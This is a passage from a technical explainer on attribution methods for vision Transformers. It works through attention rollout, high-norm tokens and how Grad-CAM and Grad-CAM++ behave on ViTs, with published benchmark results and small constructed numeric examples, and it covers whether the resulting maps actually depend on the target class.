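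The benefit for attention maps varied. Jiang and colleagues turned the class token's last-layer attention into an outline of the object and scored its overlap with the true outline. The score rose from 34.7 to 40.0 for OpenCLIP but only from 38.3 to 38.9 for DINOv2-L. The share of correctly labelled pixels fell slightly for OpenCLIP, from 76.0 to 74.2 percent. In a separate test of finding objects from the model's internal features, DINOv2-L improved from 32.2 to 53.8 percent and OpenCLIP hardly changed. The experiments did not test rollout. Rollout multiplies attention from the same layers, so it should benefit too, but the gain may differ in size.

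High norm and high attention don't always coincide. Baxevanakis and colleagues show images on which DINOv2-L has a dominant patch in its attention map but no corresponding outlier among its token norms. They argue that Darcet and colleagues equated the two because they examined DINOv2-G, in which the attention and norm maps are nearly identical. Jiang and colleagues did find high-norm tokens in DINOv2-L, so the mismatch may depend on the image or on the layer where one measures the norm. Rollout uses only the attention, so checking a model for high-norm tokens can miss patches that will be bright in its rollout maps. Grad-CAM uses the token vectors themselves, so their norms can affect its maps directly.

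Model size doesn't reliably predict whether a model has high-norm tokens either. Baxevanakis and colleagues also found them in small models such as OpenCLIP-B and DeiT3-S, although Darcet and colleagues had associated them with large ones. DINOv2-B had none. In Swin and PVT, vision Transformers that process images at several resolutions, high-norm tokens contained different kinds of information from those in plain ViTs.

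### How one patch becomes a bright spot

Suppose a dog covers 20 of the 196 patches in a photograph, and one patch of sky becomes a high-norm token after layer 6 of a 12-layer ViT. In layers 1 to 6, attention is uniform. In layers 7 to 12, each token's attention is 0.3 on the sky patch, 0.3 split equally among the 20 dog patches, and 0.4 spread evenly over all 197 tokens. The sky patch therefore gets as much extra attention as the whole dog.

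| Score in the class token's row | Sky patch | Each dog patch | Each other patch |
|---|---|---|---|
| Layers 7 to 12 only | 0.297 | 0.0168 | 0.0020 |
| All twelve layers | 0.0096 | 0.0053 | 0.0050 |
| After rescaling to between 0 and 1 | 1 | 0.05 | 0 |

The early layers almost erase the differences between patches, reducing the sky patch's score from about 150 times that of an ordinary background patch to less than twice. Rescaling then stretches the remaining differences over the full range of brightness, so the sky patch appears at full brightness. The dog appears at 5 percent because its share of the attention is divided among 20 patches.

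The example also shows how blurring leads to noise. After twelve layers, a dog patch scores only 0.0002 higher than a background patch. If all tokens in the first layer gave one background patch 9 percent more attention than average, that patch would look as bright as the dog. Multiplying the attention matrices shrinks the useful differences so much that slight unevenness in the early layers can match them, and rescaling enlarges both.

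The bright spot would mislead readers about the sky itself. To test what happens to a patch's content, Jiang and colleagues used photographs with a misleading word written on the object. In the original CLIP model, the word caused the wrong answer in 50.5 percent of cases. When they moved high-norm tokens onto the patches with the word, this fell to 7.5 percent, about the same as after blanking out the word in the image. A high-norm token thus hides most of what its patch shows. The model may rely heavily on the token, but mainly for information collected from the rest of the image.

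Rollout can pass a token's score back to the patches that supplied this information. In the example, attention in the early layers is uniform, so rollout spreads nearly all of the sky token's score across the whole image. However, the fixed residual share always leaves some of the score at the token's own position, even if an MLP block has overwritten what was there. Moving the high-norm token into a register would remove the spot. If the 0.3 of attention went to the register and nothing else changed, the dog patches would have the highest scores and appear at full brightness.

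### Partial repairs

Other fixes change the rollout computation but not the model. A simple fix is to set the smallest weights in each attention matrix to zero and rescale the rows before multiplying. Where tokens attend strongly to different places, their rows then overlap less and converge more slowly. This does little about bright spots, because the weights on a patch that attracts a lot of attention are never set to zero. In the example, keeping only the 21 largest weights per row in layers 7 to 12 would remove the background but raise the dog's brightness only from 5 to just under 6 percent of the sky patch's.

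*There is More to Attention* filters after the multiplication. It computes a separate rollout for each head number, multiplying head 1 of every layer, then head 2 of every layer, and so on. In each rollout, it sets scores to 1 if they exceed the mean by at least a chosen number of standard deviations, and to 0 otherwise. It then adds up the filtered maps, giving more weight to heads with a higher maximum. Matching heads by number is arbitrary, because heads with the same number in different layers have no special connection.

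The paper compared filtered and standard rollout on photographs of Mexican buildings and on SALICON, a set of everyday scenes with several objects. Deletion removes the highest-scoring pixels first and measures how much of the model's confidence remains, while insertion adds them first and measures how quickly confidence returns.

| Measure | Buildings, rollout | Buildings, filtered | SALICON, rollout | SALICON, filtered |
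|---|---|---|---|---|
| Deletion (lower is better) | 0.345 | 0.323 | 0.324 | 0.323 |
| Insertion (higher is better) | 0.848 | 0.867 | 0.517 | 0.518 |
| Agreement with where people looked | 0.702 | 0.773 | 0.570 | 0.581 |

Filtering most clearly improves agreement with human gaze, which measures plausibility rather than faithfulness. It made almost no difference to deletion or insertion scores on the SALICON scenes. The filter adds only about a thousandth of a second per image, but it can keep the wrong patches. In the dog example, the sky patch is nearly 14 standard deviations above the mean and each dog patch is only about half of one above it, so a cutoff at one standard deviation would remove the dog and keep the sky.

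Another approach is to multiply the attention matrices of only some layers. In *Token-Oriented Semantic Communication with Pretrained Vision Transformers*, Im, Kim and colleagues (2026) found that the class token's attention in DeiT-Tiny, a small 12-layer ViT, was noisy in the early layers, concentrated on the main object in the middle layers and drifted towards parts of the background in the final ones. They therefore ran rollout on layers 7 to 12 only.

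Leaving out the early layers removes their noise and halves the number of multiplications. But the map then treats each token entering layer 7 as if it still represented only its original patch, which loses part of what rollout was designed to do. Bright spots from the later layers also remain. In the dog example, using only layers 7 to 12 gives the same rescaled map as using all twelve, with the dog at 5 percent.

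Im and colleagues used the maps to decide which parts of an image a small device should send to a more powerful classifier on a server. They report that rollout over layers 7 to 12 estimated relevance more accurately than full rollout or last-layer attention. It needed only a single forward pass, and over most of the range they tested it matched or exceeded a method that uses gradients of the predicted class. They chose these layers by experiment for DeiT-Tiny, so other models may need different ones. The server ran a much larger model, DeiT-III-Large. Its accuracy shows whether the selected patches are useful for recognising the object, but DeiT-Tiny may have relied on other patches for its answer.

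## What Grad-CAM computes on a vision Transformer

On a vision Transformer, whether Grad-CAM's map changes with the target class depends on which internal values the method uses and how it averages the gradients. The original paper specified both for convolutional networks. Applying Grad-CAM to a vision Transformer requires choosing them again, and some combinations produce a blank map or the same map for every class.

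### The original formula

In a convolutional network, each filter of a layer produces a grid of numbers that shows how strongly the filter responds at each position. These grids are the layer's channels. Write Fᵢₖ for the value of channel k at position i, n for the number of positions and y for the logit of the target class. Selvaraju, Cogswell and colleagues (2016), in *Grad-CAM*, compute a weight for each channel and then a score M for each position:

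wₖ = (1/n) Σᵢ ∂y/∂Fᵢₖ

Mᵢ = ReLU(Σₖ wₖFᵢₖ)

A channel's weight is the average effect on the logit of slightly raising that channel at one position. The second line adds up the weighted channels at each position, and the ReLU replaces negative sums with zero. The attribution map is the resulting grid of scores, enlarged to the size of the image.

Selvaraju and colleagues used the last convolutional layer because deep layers respond to object parts, while the fully connected layers after it discard position. Maps from shallower layers separated classes less well. They added the ReLU because negative sums probably belong to other classes in the image. Without it, the maps sometimes covered more than the target class.

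Averaging the gradients makes sense when the classifier itself averages over positions. Suppose the network pools each channel and multiplies the averages by learned weights v:

y = Σₖ vₖ · (1/n) Σᵢ Fᵢₖ

The gradient ∂y/∂Fᵢₖ is then vₖ/n at every position, so averaging it over positions loses no information. Swapping the two sums gives y = (1/n) Σᵢ (Σₖ vₖFᵢₖ). Apart from the ReLU and a constant factor, each score in the map is that position's share of the logit. An older method, class activation mapping (CAM), computes this map directly from the weights v, but it works only on networks built this way. Grad-CAM gives the same result on those networks and can also run on others.

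On the others, the average is an approximation. If fully connected layers follow the last convolution, the same channel can help the class at one position and hurt it at another. *Attention Guided CAM* (Leem and Seo, 2024) mentions HiResCAM, a variant that avoids the average by multiplying each value by its own gradient. Averaging was already a problem before vision Transformers, but their classifiers make it more serious.

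### Why the last layer gives a blank map

The most direct way to apply Grad-CAM to ViT-Base always produces a blank map. It takes the output of the last layer, drops the class token and arranges the 196 patch tokens in a 14 × 14 grid, treating each of the 768 entries of a token's vector as a channel.

The reason lies in how the model computes the logit. If z₀ is the class token's final vector and u is the classifier's weight vector for the target class, then, leaving out a constant,

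y = u · LN(z₀)

The final patch vectors z₁ to z₁₉₆ do not appear in this formula, so ∂y/∂zᵢ = 0 for every patch. All the channel weights and scores are therefore zero. Chefer and colleagues point out that only the class token has a nonzero gradient at this stage.

Using activations from slightly earlier in the last layer doesn't help. Only attention moves information between tokens, so after the last layer's attention, a patch token can no longer affect the class token. The patch token's gradient is therefore zero from the outputs of the attention heads onward.

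Patch tokens last affect the logit in the final attention block, where the class token attends to them through their keys and values. Grad-CAM therefore has to use either the patch tokens before they enter that block or the class token's attention weights on them. Nishankar and colleagues used the normalised tokens that enter the last block, which they describe as the standard recipe in pytorch-grad-cam, a code library for such methods.

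Using the class token's gradient as the channel weights also gives a map from the final layer. The score of patch i is then the dot product of that gradient and the patch's vector zᵢ. It measures how far zᵢ points in a direction that would raise the logit if the class token moved that way. The map may well highlight the dog, but it does not show what the patch contributed, because the classifier does not use zᵢ.

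Models that average their final patch tokens don't have this problem. Every patch token gets a gradient, and with a linear classifier these gradients are equal, as in the pooled convolutional network. For Transformer-type models without a class token, Nishankar and colleagues could use the final feature map.

### The choices behind one map

Wall and colleagues list six places in each layer where one could read the features. The last column of the table follows from the argument above.

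| Features | Channels | Gradient at the patches in the last layer |
|---|---|---|
| Normalised tokens entering attention | 768 vector entries | Yes |
| Attention weights | 12 heads | Only for the class token's row |
| Outputs of the attention heads | 64 entries in each of 12 heads | None |
| Normalised tokens entering the MLP block | 768 vector entries | None |
| Output of the MLP block | 768 vector entries | None |
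| Output of the whole layer | 768 vector entries | None |

The meaning of a Grad-CAM map depends on the features used to compute it. A map from token vectors shows where the vectors contain features that raise the class logit. A map from attention weights shows which tokens the class token attended to, with more weight on the heads that matter for the target class. Head outputs combine both kinds of information, because they contain what each token gathered from all the others. The MLP block's output is only what that block adds to a token, while the whole layer's output also includes what the token already carried.

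The channel weights can come from the gradients at the patch tokens or at the class token. Averaging the gradients over the patches measures the average effect on the logit of slightly raising a channel at one patch. The class token's gradient measures the effect of raising that channel in the class token. Using it to weight patch tokens assumes that a channel represents the same thing in both kinds of token, which the architecture doesn't guarantee.

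The choice of layer also affects the map. Selvaraju and colleagues had good reason to prefer the last layer, but on a ViT that layer has the fewest usable gradients. Wall and colleagues drew maps for all twelve layers of a ViT-B/16 (ViT-Base with 16-pixel patches) on a photograph of a terrier, and the middle layers often gave more plausible maps than the final one. Some maps covered the dog, others its surroundings, and some looked almost inverted. This single example shows how much the maps can differ, but not which is the most faithful.

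Six kinds of features, twelve layers and two kinds of gradient give 144 combinations, some of which produce blank maps. Wall and colleagues also count maps of raw attention and arrive at well over 100 plausible maps for a single model and image. This total doesn't include the choice of whether to sum the heads before or after the ReLU, or whether to explain the logit or the probability.

### How averaging can erase the class

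Chefer and colleagues applied Grad-CAM to the class token's attention weights in the last layer and called this "the best way we found". The attention heads can then serve as the channels. In the dog-and-cat image, head 1 gives the dog patch a weight of 0.7 and the cat patch 0.1, and head 2 does the reverse.

Now suppose that reading more from the dog patch raises the "dog" logit and reading more from the cat patch lowers it. Let the gradient of the "dog" logit be +1.0 at the dog patch and −0.6 at the cat patch, in both heads. For the "cat" logit, let the two values be swapped. The gradients clearly distinguish the classes. Grad-CAM then averages them over the patches:

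weight of each head for "dog": (1.0 − 0.6) / 2 = 0.2

weight of each head for "cat": (−0.6 + 1.0) / 2 = 0.2

The patch scores are the same for both classes:

dog patch: 0.2 × 0.7 + 0.2 × 0.1 = 0.16

cat patch: 0.2 × 0.1 + 0.2 × 0.7 = 0.16

The gradient knew the class, and the average erased it. Grad-CAM is class-insensitive here even though the class is in its formula.

The result in this constructed example depends on both heads having the same gradients, so it does not hold in general. Suppose instead that for "dog" the gradients are +1.0 and −0.2 in head 1, and +0.2 and −0.6 in head 2. The head weights become 0.4 and −0.2. The dog patch then scores 0.26, and the cat patch scores −0.10, which the ReLU sets to zero. If the heads' roles are reversed for "cat", the map moves to the cat patch. Averaging the gradients preserves class information when different channels matter for different classes.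 This is often true of filters that respond to particular object parts, but not necessarily of attention heads.

With the original gradients, multiplying each attention weight by its own gradient also solves the problem. The dog patch then scores 1.0 × 0.7 + 1.0 × 0.1 = 0.8 for "dog". The cat patch scores −0.6 × 0.1 − 0.6 × 0.7 = −0.48, or zero after the ReLU. Wall and colleagues found several papers that multiply entry by entry and still call the result Grad-CAM or a similar name. Two papers could therefore show different "Grad-CAM" maps for this image, only one of which separates the animals.

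Explaining the probability instead of the logit does not fix the averaging problem, even though the probability's gradient contrasts the target class with its competitors. In the example with equal gradients in both heads, suppose "dog" and "cat" are the only two classes, each with a probability of one half. The gradient of the "dog" probability is then a quarter of the difference between the two logits' gradients, or +0.4 at the dog patch and −0.4 at the cat patch. These values average to zero, so the map is blank.

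### Keeping the gradients at their patches

Leem and Seo use the class token's row of the attention matrices because it has one entry per patch, whereas the class token's own vector has no positions. They set negative gradients to zero, multiply the rest by the attention features entry by entry, and add up the results over all heads and layers.

Their gradients reach earlier layers only along the class token's own path, through the residual connections and MLP blocks. The method therefore counts information the class token received directly from a patch, for example in layer 5. It leaves out information that first moved from that patch to another and reached the class token later, as well as how a change in layer 5 would alter the class token's attention in later layers.

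Leem and Seo change the attention features too. They observed isolated peaks on plain background and attributed these to the softmax, which exaggerates differences between raw attention scores. If two patches have raw scores of 3 and 0, the softmax gives the first about 20 times the weight of the second. A sigmoid, which squeezes each score separately into the range from 0 to 1, gives it less than twice as much. They use the sigmoid values for the map and leave the model unchanged.

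This should make the peaks less prominent, but the map no longer uses the weights the model used. If the model draws 20 times as much from one patch, a faithful map should show that. The softmax is also unlikely to be the whole cause. Jiang and colleagues moved such peaks to other positions by editing a few neurons in an MLP block, without changing the softmax.

### Other sources of noise

Even where the class survives, several features of vision Transformers can put high scores in the wrong places.

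**Mixed tokens.** The tokens entering layer 12 have passed through eleven attention blocks. Grad-CAM assigns each token's whole score to the patch where the token started, although part of its content came from other patches. Rollout is designed to trace that content back. Nishankar and colleagues saw a possible effect of mixing in EfficientViT, whose attention lets every position use information from the whole image. On 20 images, the strength of its final features varied only about half as much between positions as in Swin-B, which attends within local windows. They suggest that this smaller variation explains why Grad-CAM often misses the object on EfficientViT.

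**Signed features.** Selvaraju and colleagues used feature maps after a ReLU, where zero meant that a filter had not detected its feature. The token vectors of a ViT contain positive and negative numbers, and normalisation centres them around zero before applying a learned scale and shift. A patch can then get a positive score from a negative weight multiplied by a negative value, as when a weight of −0.5 and a value of −2 add +1 to the score. This may be real evidence for the class, but zero no longer means that a feature is absent, so a positive score is harder to interpret as a feature detected in that patch.

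If a background token's vector points in the same direction as its neighbours' but has ten times the norm, its Grad-CAM score is ten times as high. This affects maps computed from a whole layer's output most. Using normalised tokens removes most of the effect because their norms are similar. Maps computed from attention weights can still have a bright spot at a high-norm token, because these tokens often receive large attention weights.

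**Coarse grids.** ViT-B/16 gives one score per 16 × 16 pixel patch. Swin-B, PVT-v2 and MaxViT-S end in a 7 × 7 grid, so each cell covers 32 × 32 pixels of a 224 × 224 image. Nishankar and colleagues traced the square blocks in these models' maps to enlarging the 7 × 7 grid to image size. PVT-v2 and MaxViT-S show the same blocks as Swin-B without using shifted windows, so Swin's windows are probably not the cause.

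### What papers report

Few papers give enough detail to tell which of these maps they show. In April 2026, Wall and colleagues searched the open archives of major computer vision and machine learning conferences, and the journal *IEEE Access*, for papers since 2021 that mention both Grad-CAM and vision Transformers. From about 550 candidates, they selected 175 for their audit and read them all.

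| Source given for the method | Papers | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Only methods made for convolutional networks | 101 | 58% |
| A justification, or a ViT adaptation that the paper follows | 26 | 15% |
| A ViT adaptation, without saying that the paper follows it | 18 | 10% |
| Only the pytorch-grad-cam code | 17 | 10% |
| None | 13 | 7% |

The 26 papers with a justification or a clear source used 13 distinct adaptations. Eight papers followed the one from ALBEF, a model that combines images and text, and three followed the one from Chefer and colleagues. Nine of the others each appeared in only one paper in the sample.

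The 58 percent figure probably overstates the problem somewhat, because the audit counts Swin and similar models as vision Transformers. The original formula carries over fairly well to such models when they average their final features, so citing only the original method leaves less unexplained for Swin than for a ViT with a class token. Readers still need to know which layer and features the paper used.

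Of the 175 papers, 135 used the maps only as illustrations. Another 23 used them as a component of a system, for example to suggest the outline of an object, and 17 used them for measurements. An unclear method is a bigger problem in these last 40 papers, because it can change their results as well as their figures.

Two Grad-CAM programs may produce different maps even when they use the same layer and features. Nishankar and colleagues ran Grad-CAM on ViT-B/16 with pytorch-grad-cam and with a short program of their own, and they describe both as using the normalised tokens that enter the last block. They measured Max-Sensitivity, the largest change they found in a map after small random changes to the image, so lower values mean more stable maps. The average was 1.94 with the library and 0.27 with their own program. The library run covered 1,000 images and the other only 100, but a sevenfold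 difference suggests that details of the code also affect the maps.

### Grad-CAM++ and its unstable weights

Grad-CAM++, a variant of Grad-CAM, shows the most striking instability in that benchmark. *Grad-CAM++* (Chattopadhyay, Sarkar and colleagues, 2017) introduced it to correct Grad-CAM's preference for features that cover a large area. In the paper's example, three channels respond at 15, 4 and 2 of 80 positions, and the gradient is 1 wherever a channel responds. Grad-CAM weights the channels 15/80, 4/80 and 2/80, so the smaller objects fade from the map.

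Grad-CAM++ uses only positive gradients and gives each position its own coefficient α:

wₖ = Σᵢ αᵢₖ · ReLU(∂Y/∂Fᵢₖ)

αᵢₖ = D₂ / (2D₂ + SₖD₃)

Here Y is the class score, D₂ and D₃ are its second and third derivatives with respect to Fᵢₖ, and Sₖ is the sum of channel k over all positions. The derivation assumes a pooled, linear classifier, but the second and third derivatives of a linear score are zero, so α would be zero divided by zero. Chattopadhyay and colleagues therefore take the derivatives of a score that has passed through an exponential or a softmax.

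With the exponential, the formula becomes much simpler. Let Y = eʸ and let g be the ordinary gradient ∂y/∂Fᵢₖ. If y is locally linear in the features, the first three derivatives of Y are eʸg, eʸg² and eʸg³, so

αᵢₖ = g² / (2g² + Sₖg³) = 1 / (2 + gSₖ)

The program needs only the first gradient and its powers. The blog post *Discussion: Computation Analysis of GradCAM++* explains that this avoids higher derivatives, which deep learning libraries handle poorly. It adds that the last convolution is usually followed by pooling, linear and ReLU layers, which are all locally linear. In the example with three channels, the weights become 15/17, 4/6 and 2/4, so the largest is less than twice the smallest, down from 7.5 times.

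Nishankar and colleagues measured an average Max-Sensitivity for Grad-CAM++ of 0.19 on ResNet-50, a convolutional network, and 17.2 on ViT-B/16. A few images dominate the ViT-B/16 average. When the researchers repeated the test on 100 images, the mean was 18.1 but the median was about 2, and the worst image scored 523. Another 12 images gave no usable map. The typical Grad-CAM++ map was also unstable compared with plain Grad-CAM, which had a median of 0.24 in the same test.

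They attribute this to the denominator of α. They argue that when attention connects all tokens, the third derivatives take different signs at different positions and can cancel the second derivative. The denominator then comes close to zero and α becomes enormous. Swin-B and PVT-v2, whose attention is more restricted, had stable maps, which seems consistent with this explanation.

But programs for Grad-CAM++ usually don't compute the second and third derivatives. The tutorial *Grad-CAM++ in PyTorch*, for example, squares and cubes the first gradient instead. Nishankar and colleagues don't state what their code does, but in their timings Grad-CAM++ took 24.0 milliseconds per map and plain Grad-CAM took 26.5. Computing true second and third derivatives for some 150,000 token entries should take far longer. If their code used powers of the gradient, cancelling third derivatives cannot be the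 cause, because it never computed any.

Their explanation is also hard to reconcile with the results on MaxViT-S and EfficientViT, where Grad-CAM++ failed too. For these models they used the final feature map, and no attention block comes after it, so even the true derivatives of the logit with respect to these features would not pass through attention.

The denominator of the simplified formula, 2 + gSₖ, can still reach zero on a ViT because the features are signed and Sₖ can be negative. After a ReLU, Sₖ is never negative, and only positive gradients count towards the channel weight, so the denominator is at least 2 and α is at most one half. If Sₖ is −50, increasing the gradient by about 5 percent, from 0.039 to 0.041, changes α from 1/0.05 = 20 to −20.

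This would also explain why Swin-B is stable despite its signed features. With a pooled linear classifier, gSₖ is the amount that channel k adds to the logit. The denominator reaches zero only if one channel out of about a thousand lowers the logit by 2 on its own, which should be rare. In ViT-B/16, the gradients differ from patch to patch, so gSₖ has no comparable limit.

Signed features could also produce blank maps. When all the channel weights are positive but many of the features are negative, the weighted sum can be negative everywhere, and the ReLU sets the whole map to zero. This may have happened on MaxViT-S, where 78 of 100 images gave no usable map. There is no direct evidence yet for either effect. A simple test would be to set negative features to zero before computing Grad-CAM++, since the denominator could then never fall below 2.

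Removing the denominator may lose little. *Grad-CAM++ is Equivalent to Grad-CAM With Positive Gradients* (2022) argues that this equivalence holds in practice. The simplified formula is consistent with this when gSₖ is small, because α is then close to one half everywhere and the weight is about half the sum of the positive gradients. Averaging positive gradients directly would avoid the exploding coefficients on a ViT, but it would not make the map class-specific. In the dog-and-cat example with equal gradients in both heads, each head gets a weight of 0.5 for either class, and both patches score 0.4.

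## What the maps show when an image contains several objects

A class-swap test is a simple way to check whether a method's attribution maps depend on the target class. Given a photograph of a dog beside a cat, one uses the same model to draw a map for "dog" and another for "cat". One can then compare the two maps by eye, compute the rank correlation between their patch scores, or check whether each map highlights the animal it was drawn for.

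The rank correlation between rollout's maps for two classes is always exactly 1. *Robust Explainability* (2021) compared maps for different classes by rank correlation on one image and found that many gradient-based methods returned nearly the same map for every class. A low correlation is harder to interpret, because two maps of random numbers also have a correlation of about 0. To tell whether the maps differ in the right way, we have to compare each one with the position of its object.

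The result also depends on which two classes are compared. *Mutual Information Preserving Back-propagation* (2021) measured the average distance between maps for two classes on convolutional networks. For deep Taylor decomposition, a relative of LRP, the two maps were sometimes almost identical. In other cases one class had a negative logit and its map was zero everywhere, which made the distance large even though the method had not separated two objects. Two classes that both have high logits are a safer choice. For example, in the dog-and-cat photograph in *Matryoshka attribution* (2026), a ViT-B/16 gives "basenji" a logit of 8.14 and "Siamese cat" 7.59.

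### The first comparison on a vision Transformer

Chefer and colleagues gave the first systematic evidence on this question for vision Transformers. They compared six methods on ViT-Base, drawing a map for each animal in a photograph of a dog and a cat and in another of an elephant and a zebra. Only the maps from Grad-CAM and from their own method, which combines relevance propagation with class gradients, changed visibly with the class, and they found Grad-CAM's maps unconvincing. Rollout and raw attention don't use the class, so their maps could not change. LRP and partial LRP, which stops at the last attention layer, do use the class, but each produced nearly the same map for both animals.

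Two photographs are little evidence, so the paper's larger tests matter more. On the 50,000 validation images of ImageNet, the researchers removed the highest-scoring pixels first and measured how much accuracy remained, so a lower score is better. They ran this test with maps for the predicted class and again with maps for the true class. In a separate test on 4,276 images with outlined objects, they measured the overlap between map and object as mean intersection over union (IoU), where IoU is the area the two regions share divided by the area they cover together.

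| Method | Pixel removal, predicted class | Pixel removal, true class | Mean IoU |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rollout | 20.05 | same map | 55.42 |
| Raw attention | 23.99 | same map | 46.37 |
| Grad-CAM | 34.06 | 33.56 | 40.82 |
| LRP | 41.94 | 41.93 | 32.89 |
| Partial LRP | 19.64 | 19.64 | 57.94 |
| Chefer and colleagues | 17.03 | 16.04 | 61.95 |

The scores for LRP and partial LRP barely changed, which agrees with the results from the two photographs. But this is a weak class-swap test because the predicted and true classes are the same whenever the model is right. Both maps are then identical, so the whole difference in scores comes from misclassified images. Even on those images, the model may have confused two similar classes that share most of their evidence.

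The table also shows that a class-agnostic map can beat a class-specific one. Rollout's mean IoU was almost 15 points higher than Grad-CAM's, and rollout also did much better on pixel removal. When the lowest-scoring pixels were removed first, a test where higher is better, rollout came second with 53.1, close behind the paper's own method at 54.16, and Grad-CAM came last with 41.52. In every column, the second-best method produced a map that depends little or not at all on the class.

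Most of these images have one main object, so a map can score well just by finding it. Tests of variants of their own method also suggest this. Replacing its attention gradients with plain attention weights lowered the mean IoU only from 61.95 to 59.88, and using only the last layer gave 59.93. Their method was also the best at finding the words that people had marked as reasons for the verdict in film reviews, but that task has only two classes, so it cannot answer the question either.

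### Four photographs in a grid

Combining photographs of different classes into one image tests whether a map depends on the class. In *DAVE*, Wróbel, Gairola and colleagues (2026) built 500 such images, each a 2 × 2 grid of ImageNet photographs from four different classes. For each class, they measured the share of the map's positive scores that fell in that class's quarter. A class-agnostic map is the same for all four classes, so its four shares sum to 100 percent and average 25 percent, however noisy the map is.

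They also measured the share of positive scores inside the object's bounding box in ordinary ImageNet photographs. The table shows the results of both tests on ViT-B/16 and DINO, a self-supervised ViT to which they added a linear classifier. LeGrad uses gradients with respect to the attention weights, AttnLRP is a version of LRP with special rules for attention, and DAVE is their own gradient-based method.

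| Method | ViT, object box | ViT, grid | DINO, object box | DINO, grid |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LeGrad | 80.1% | 47.7% | 82.3% | 29.0% |
| AttnLRP | 60.8% | 58.4% | 76.0% | 37.5% |
| Chefer and colleagues | 80.8% | 55.0% | 81.6% | 50.0% |
| DAVE | 78.6% | 60.2% | 83.4% | 51.3% |

On DINO, LeGrad put 82 percent of its positive scores inside the object box but only 29 percent in the correct quarter of the grid, hardly more than a class-agnostic map would. A test on single objects would have ranked it with the best methods. On ViT-B/16, AttnLRP scored far lower than LeGrad on the object boxes but well above it on the grids. Grids are artificial, and a model may process four small photographs differently from a natural scene.

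### Natural scenes with several objects

Su and Luo (2026), in *What Helps—and What Hurts*, compared attribution methods on ViT-B/16 using photographs from ImageNet, which usually have one labelled object, and from VOC and COCO, which often have several. They tested rollout and three methods that use class gradients: Chefer's method, Leem and Seo's AGCAM, and their own BiCAM, which keeps negative scores in the map.

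They measured localization as the IoU between the map and the object. For faithfulness, they removed patches by score, once starting with the lowest and once starting with the highest, and subtracted the second result from the first. The faithfulness tests on VOC and COCO used only images with two classes.

| Method | IoU, ImageNet | IoU, VOC | IoU, COCO | Faithfulness, ImageNet | Faithfulness, VOC | Faithfulness, COCO |
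|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rollout | 0.36 | 0.07 | 0.13 | 0.27 | 0.15 | 0.18 |
| Chefer's method | 0.20 | 0.17 | 0.12 | 0.34 | 0.40 | 0.40 |
| AGCAM | 0.52 | 0.36 | 0.28 | 0.37 | 0.43 | 0.41 |
| BiCAM | 0.54 | 0.37 | 0.30 | 0.38 | 0.46 | 0.44 |

Rollout's IoU on VOC is a fifth of its value on ImageNet. This may be partly because rollout ignores the class, but there are other possible reasons. Objects in crowded scenes tend to be smaller, so scores that spill over their edges lower the IoU more. Su and Luo also rescaled each map to between 0 and 1 and counted only scores above 0.5 as highlighted, so a single high-scoring background patch can push the whole object below the threshold. The threshold may also explain the low IoU of Chefer's method on ImageNet, where 91 percent of the highlighted area lay on the object but covered only 22 percent of it.

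AGCAM can serve as a control because it uses the class and was tested on the same images with the same threshold. Its IoU fell from 0.52 on ImageNet to 0.36 on VOC. If rollout's IoU had fallen in the same proportion, it would have been about 0.25 on VOC, but it was 0.07. On COCO, the same calculation gives 0.19, and the actual IoU was 0.13. Rollout's IoU therefore fell proportionally more than the control's on both datasets, though the extra drop was much larger on VOC. The control is imperfect, since a fixed threshold affects a map with a few bright spots more than a smooth one.

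The faithfulness scores are more convincing because they need no threshold or object outline. The three class-specific methods scored higher on two-class VOC images than on ImageNet, while rollout's score fell from 0.27 to 0.15. Rollout's score was 73 percent of AGCAM's on ImageNet but only 35 percent on VOC. This drop would be expected if rollout ranks patches of both objects highly, because removing the cat does little harm to the "dog" score and may even raise the probability of "dog", since the two classes compete.

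Rollout's noise could still account for part of the gap, as it probably does on ImageNet. A stricter control would be to compute AGCAM's map for one of the two classes and score it as an explanation of the other. If AGCAM's faithfulness then dropped to rollout's level, rollout's lack of class information would explain most of the gap.

### How much the maps change

*Decision-Aware Attention Propagation for Vision Transformer Explainability* (Jo, Jang and Park, 2026) measured class sensitivity on 800 ImageNet images from 200 classes, using the rank correlation between each image's maps for the predicted class and the runner-up. The printed formula, 1 − ρ/2, where ρ is the correlation, would give identical maps a score of 0.5. The zeros reported for rollout fit (1 − ρ)/2 instead, so the table uses that formula to recover the correlations.

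The table shows the results for ViT-B, along with a deletion score (lower is better). GMAR is a version of rollout that weights each head by class gradients, and CDAM multiplies last-layer attention by a class-specific signal. DAP, the paper's method, runs rollout with transitions weighted by a Grad-CAM map.

| Method | Class sensitivity | Rank correlation of the two maps | Deletion |
|---|---|---|---|
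| Rollout | 0.000 | 1.00 | 0.397 |
| GMAR | 0.000 | 1.00 | 0.396 |
| Chefer's method | 0.027 | 0.95 | 0.309 |
| AGCAM | 0.110 | 0.78 | 0.235 |
| LeGrad | 0.146 | 0.71 | 0.242 |
| DAP | 0.259 | 0.48 | 0.249 |
| Grad-CAM | 0.262 | 0.48 | 0.248 |
| CDAM | 0.303 | 0.39 | 0.484 |

GMAR's class sensitivity rounds to 0.000. Changing the head weights evidently alters the averaged attention matrices too little to change the ranking of the patches. DAP gets its class sensitivity from Grad-CAM. When Jo and colleagues ran ordinary rollout and applied the Grad-CAM map only at the end, class sensitivity was still 0.252.

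Chefer's method produced clearly different maps for the elephant and the zebra, yet its correlation in Jo and colleagues' test was 0.95. They did not select images with several objects, so in many cases the two classes may share most of their evidence. Another possible explanation is that the method responds too little to the class, and these data can't distinguish between the two.

Maps that change more with the target class aren't necessarily better. CDAM's maps changed most but had the worst deletion score of the eight methods, while AGCAM had the best score with much smaller changes. Two unrelated random maps would have a class sensitivity of about 0.5, higher than any real method in the table.

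### Why a method can use the class and still ignore it

LRP starts from the logit of the target class, but several versions of it lose information about that class as they propagate relevance back to the image. Sixt, Granz and Landgraf (2020) explain why in *When Explanations Lie*. Their argument concerns convolutional networks and a common rule that divides a neuron's relevance among its inputs in proportion to their positive contributions and ignores the negative ones.

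For a given image, each layer's rule amounts to multiplying by a matrix Z with no negative entries. If v is a vector that selects the target class, the relevance r at the input is

r = Z₁Z₂ … Zₙv

Sixt and colleagues prove that, under mild conditions, a long product of non-negative matrices approaches a matrix of rank one. Such a matrix has the form cγᵀ, where c and γ are fixed vectors, so

r ≈ c(γᵀv)

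The term in brackets is a single number. The class can change that number but not the pattern c, and rescaling the map for display removes the number.

A network with one "dog" unit and one "cat" unit per layer shows how quickly this can happen. Suppose each dog unit passes 80 percent of its relevance to the dog unit in the layer below and 20 percent to the cat unit there. Each cat unit passes 60 percent of its relevance to the dog unit in the layer below and 40 percent to the cat unit.

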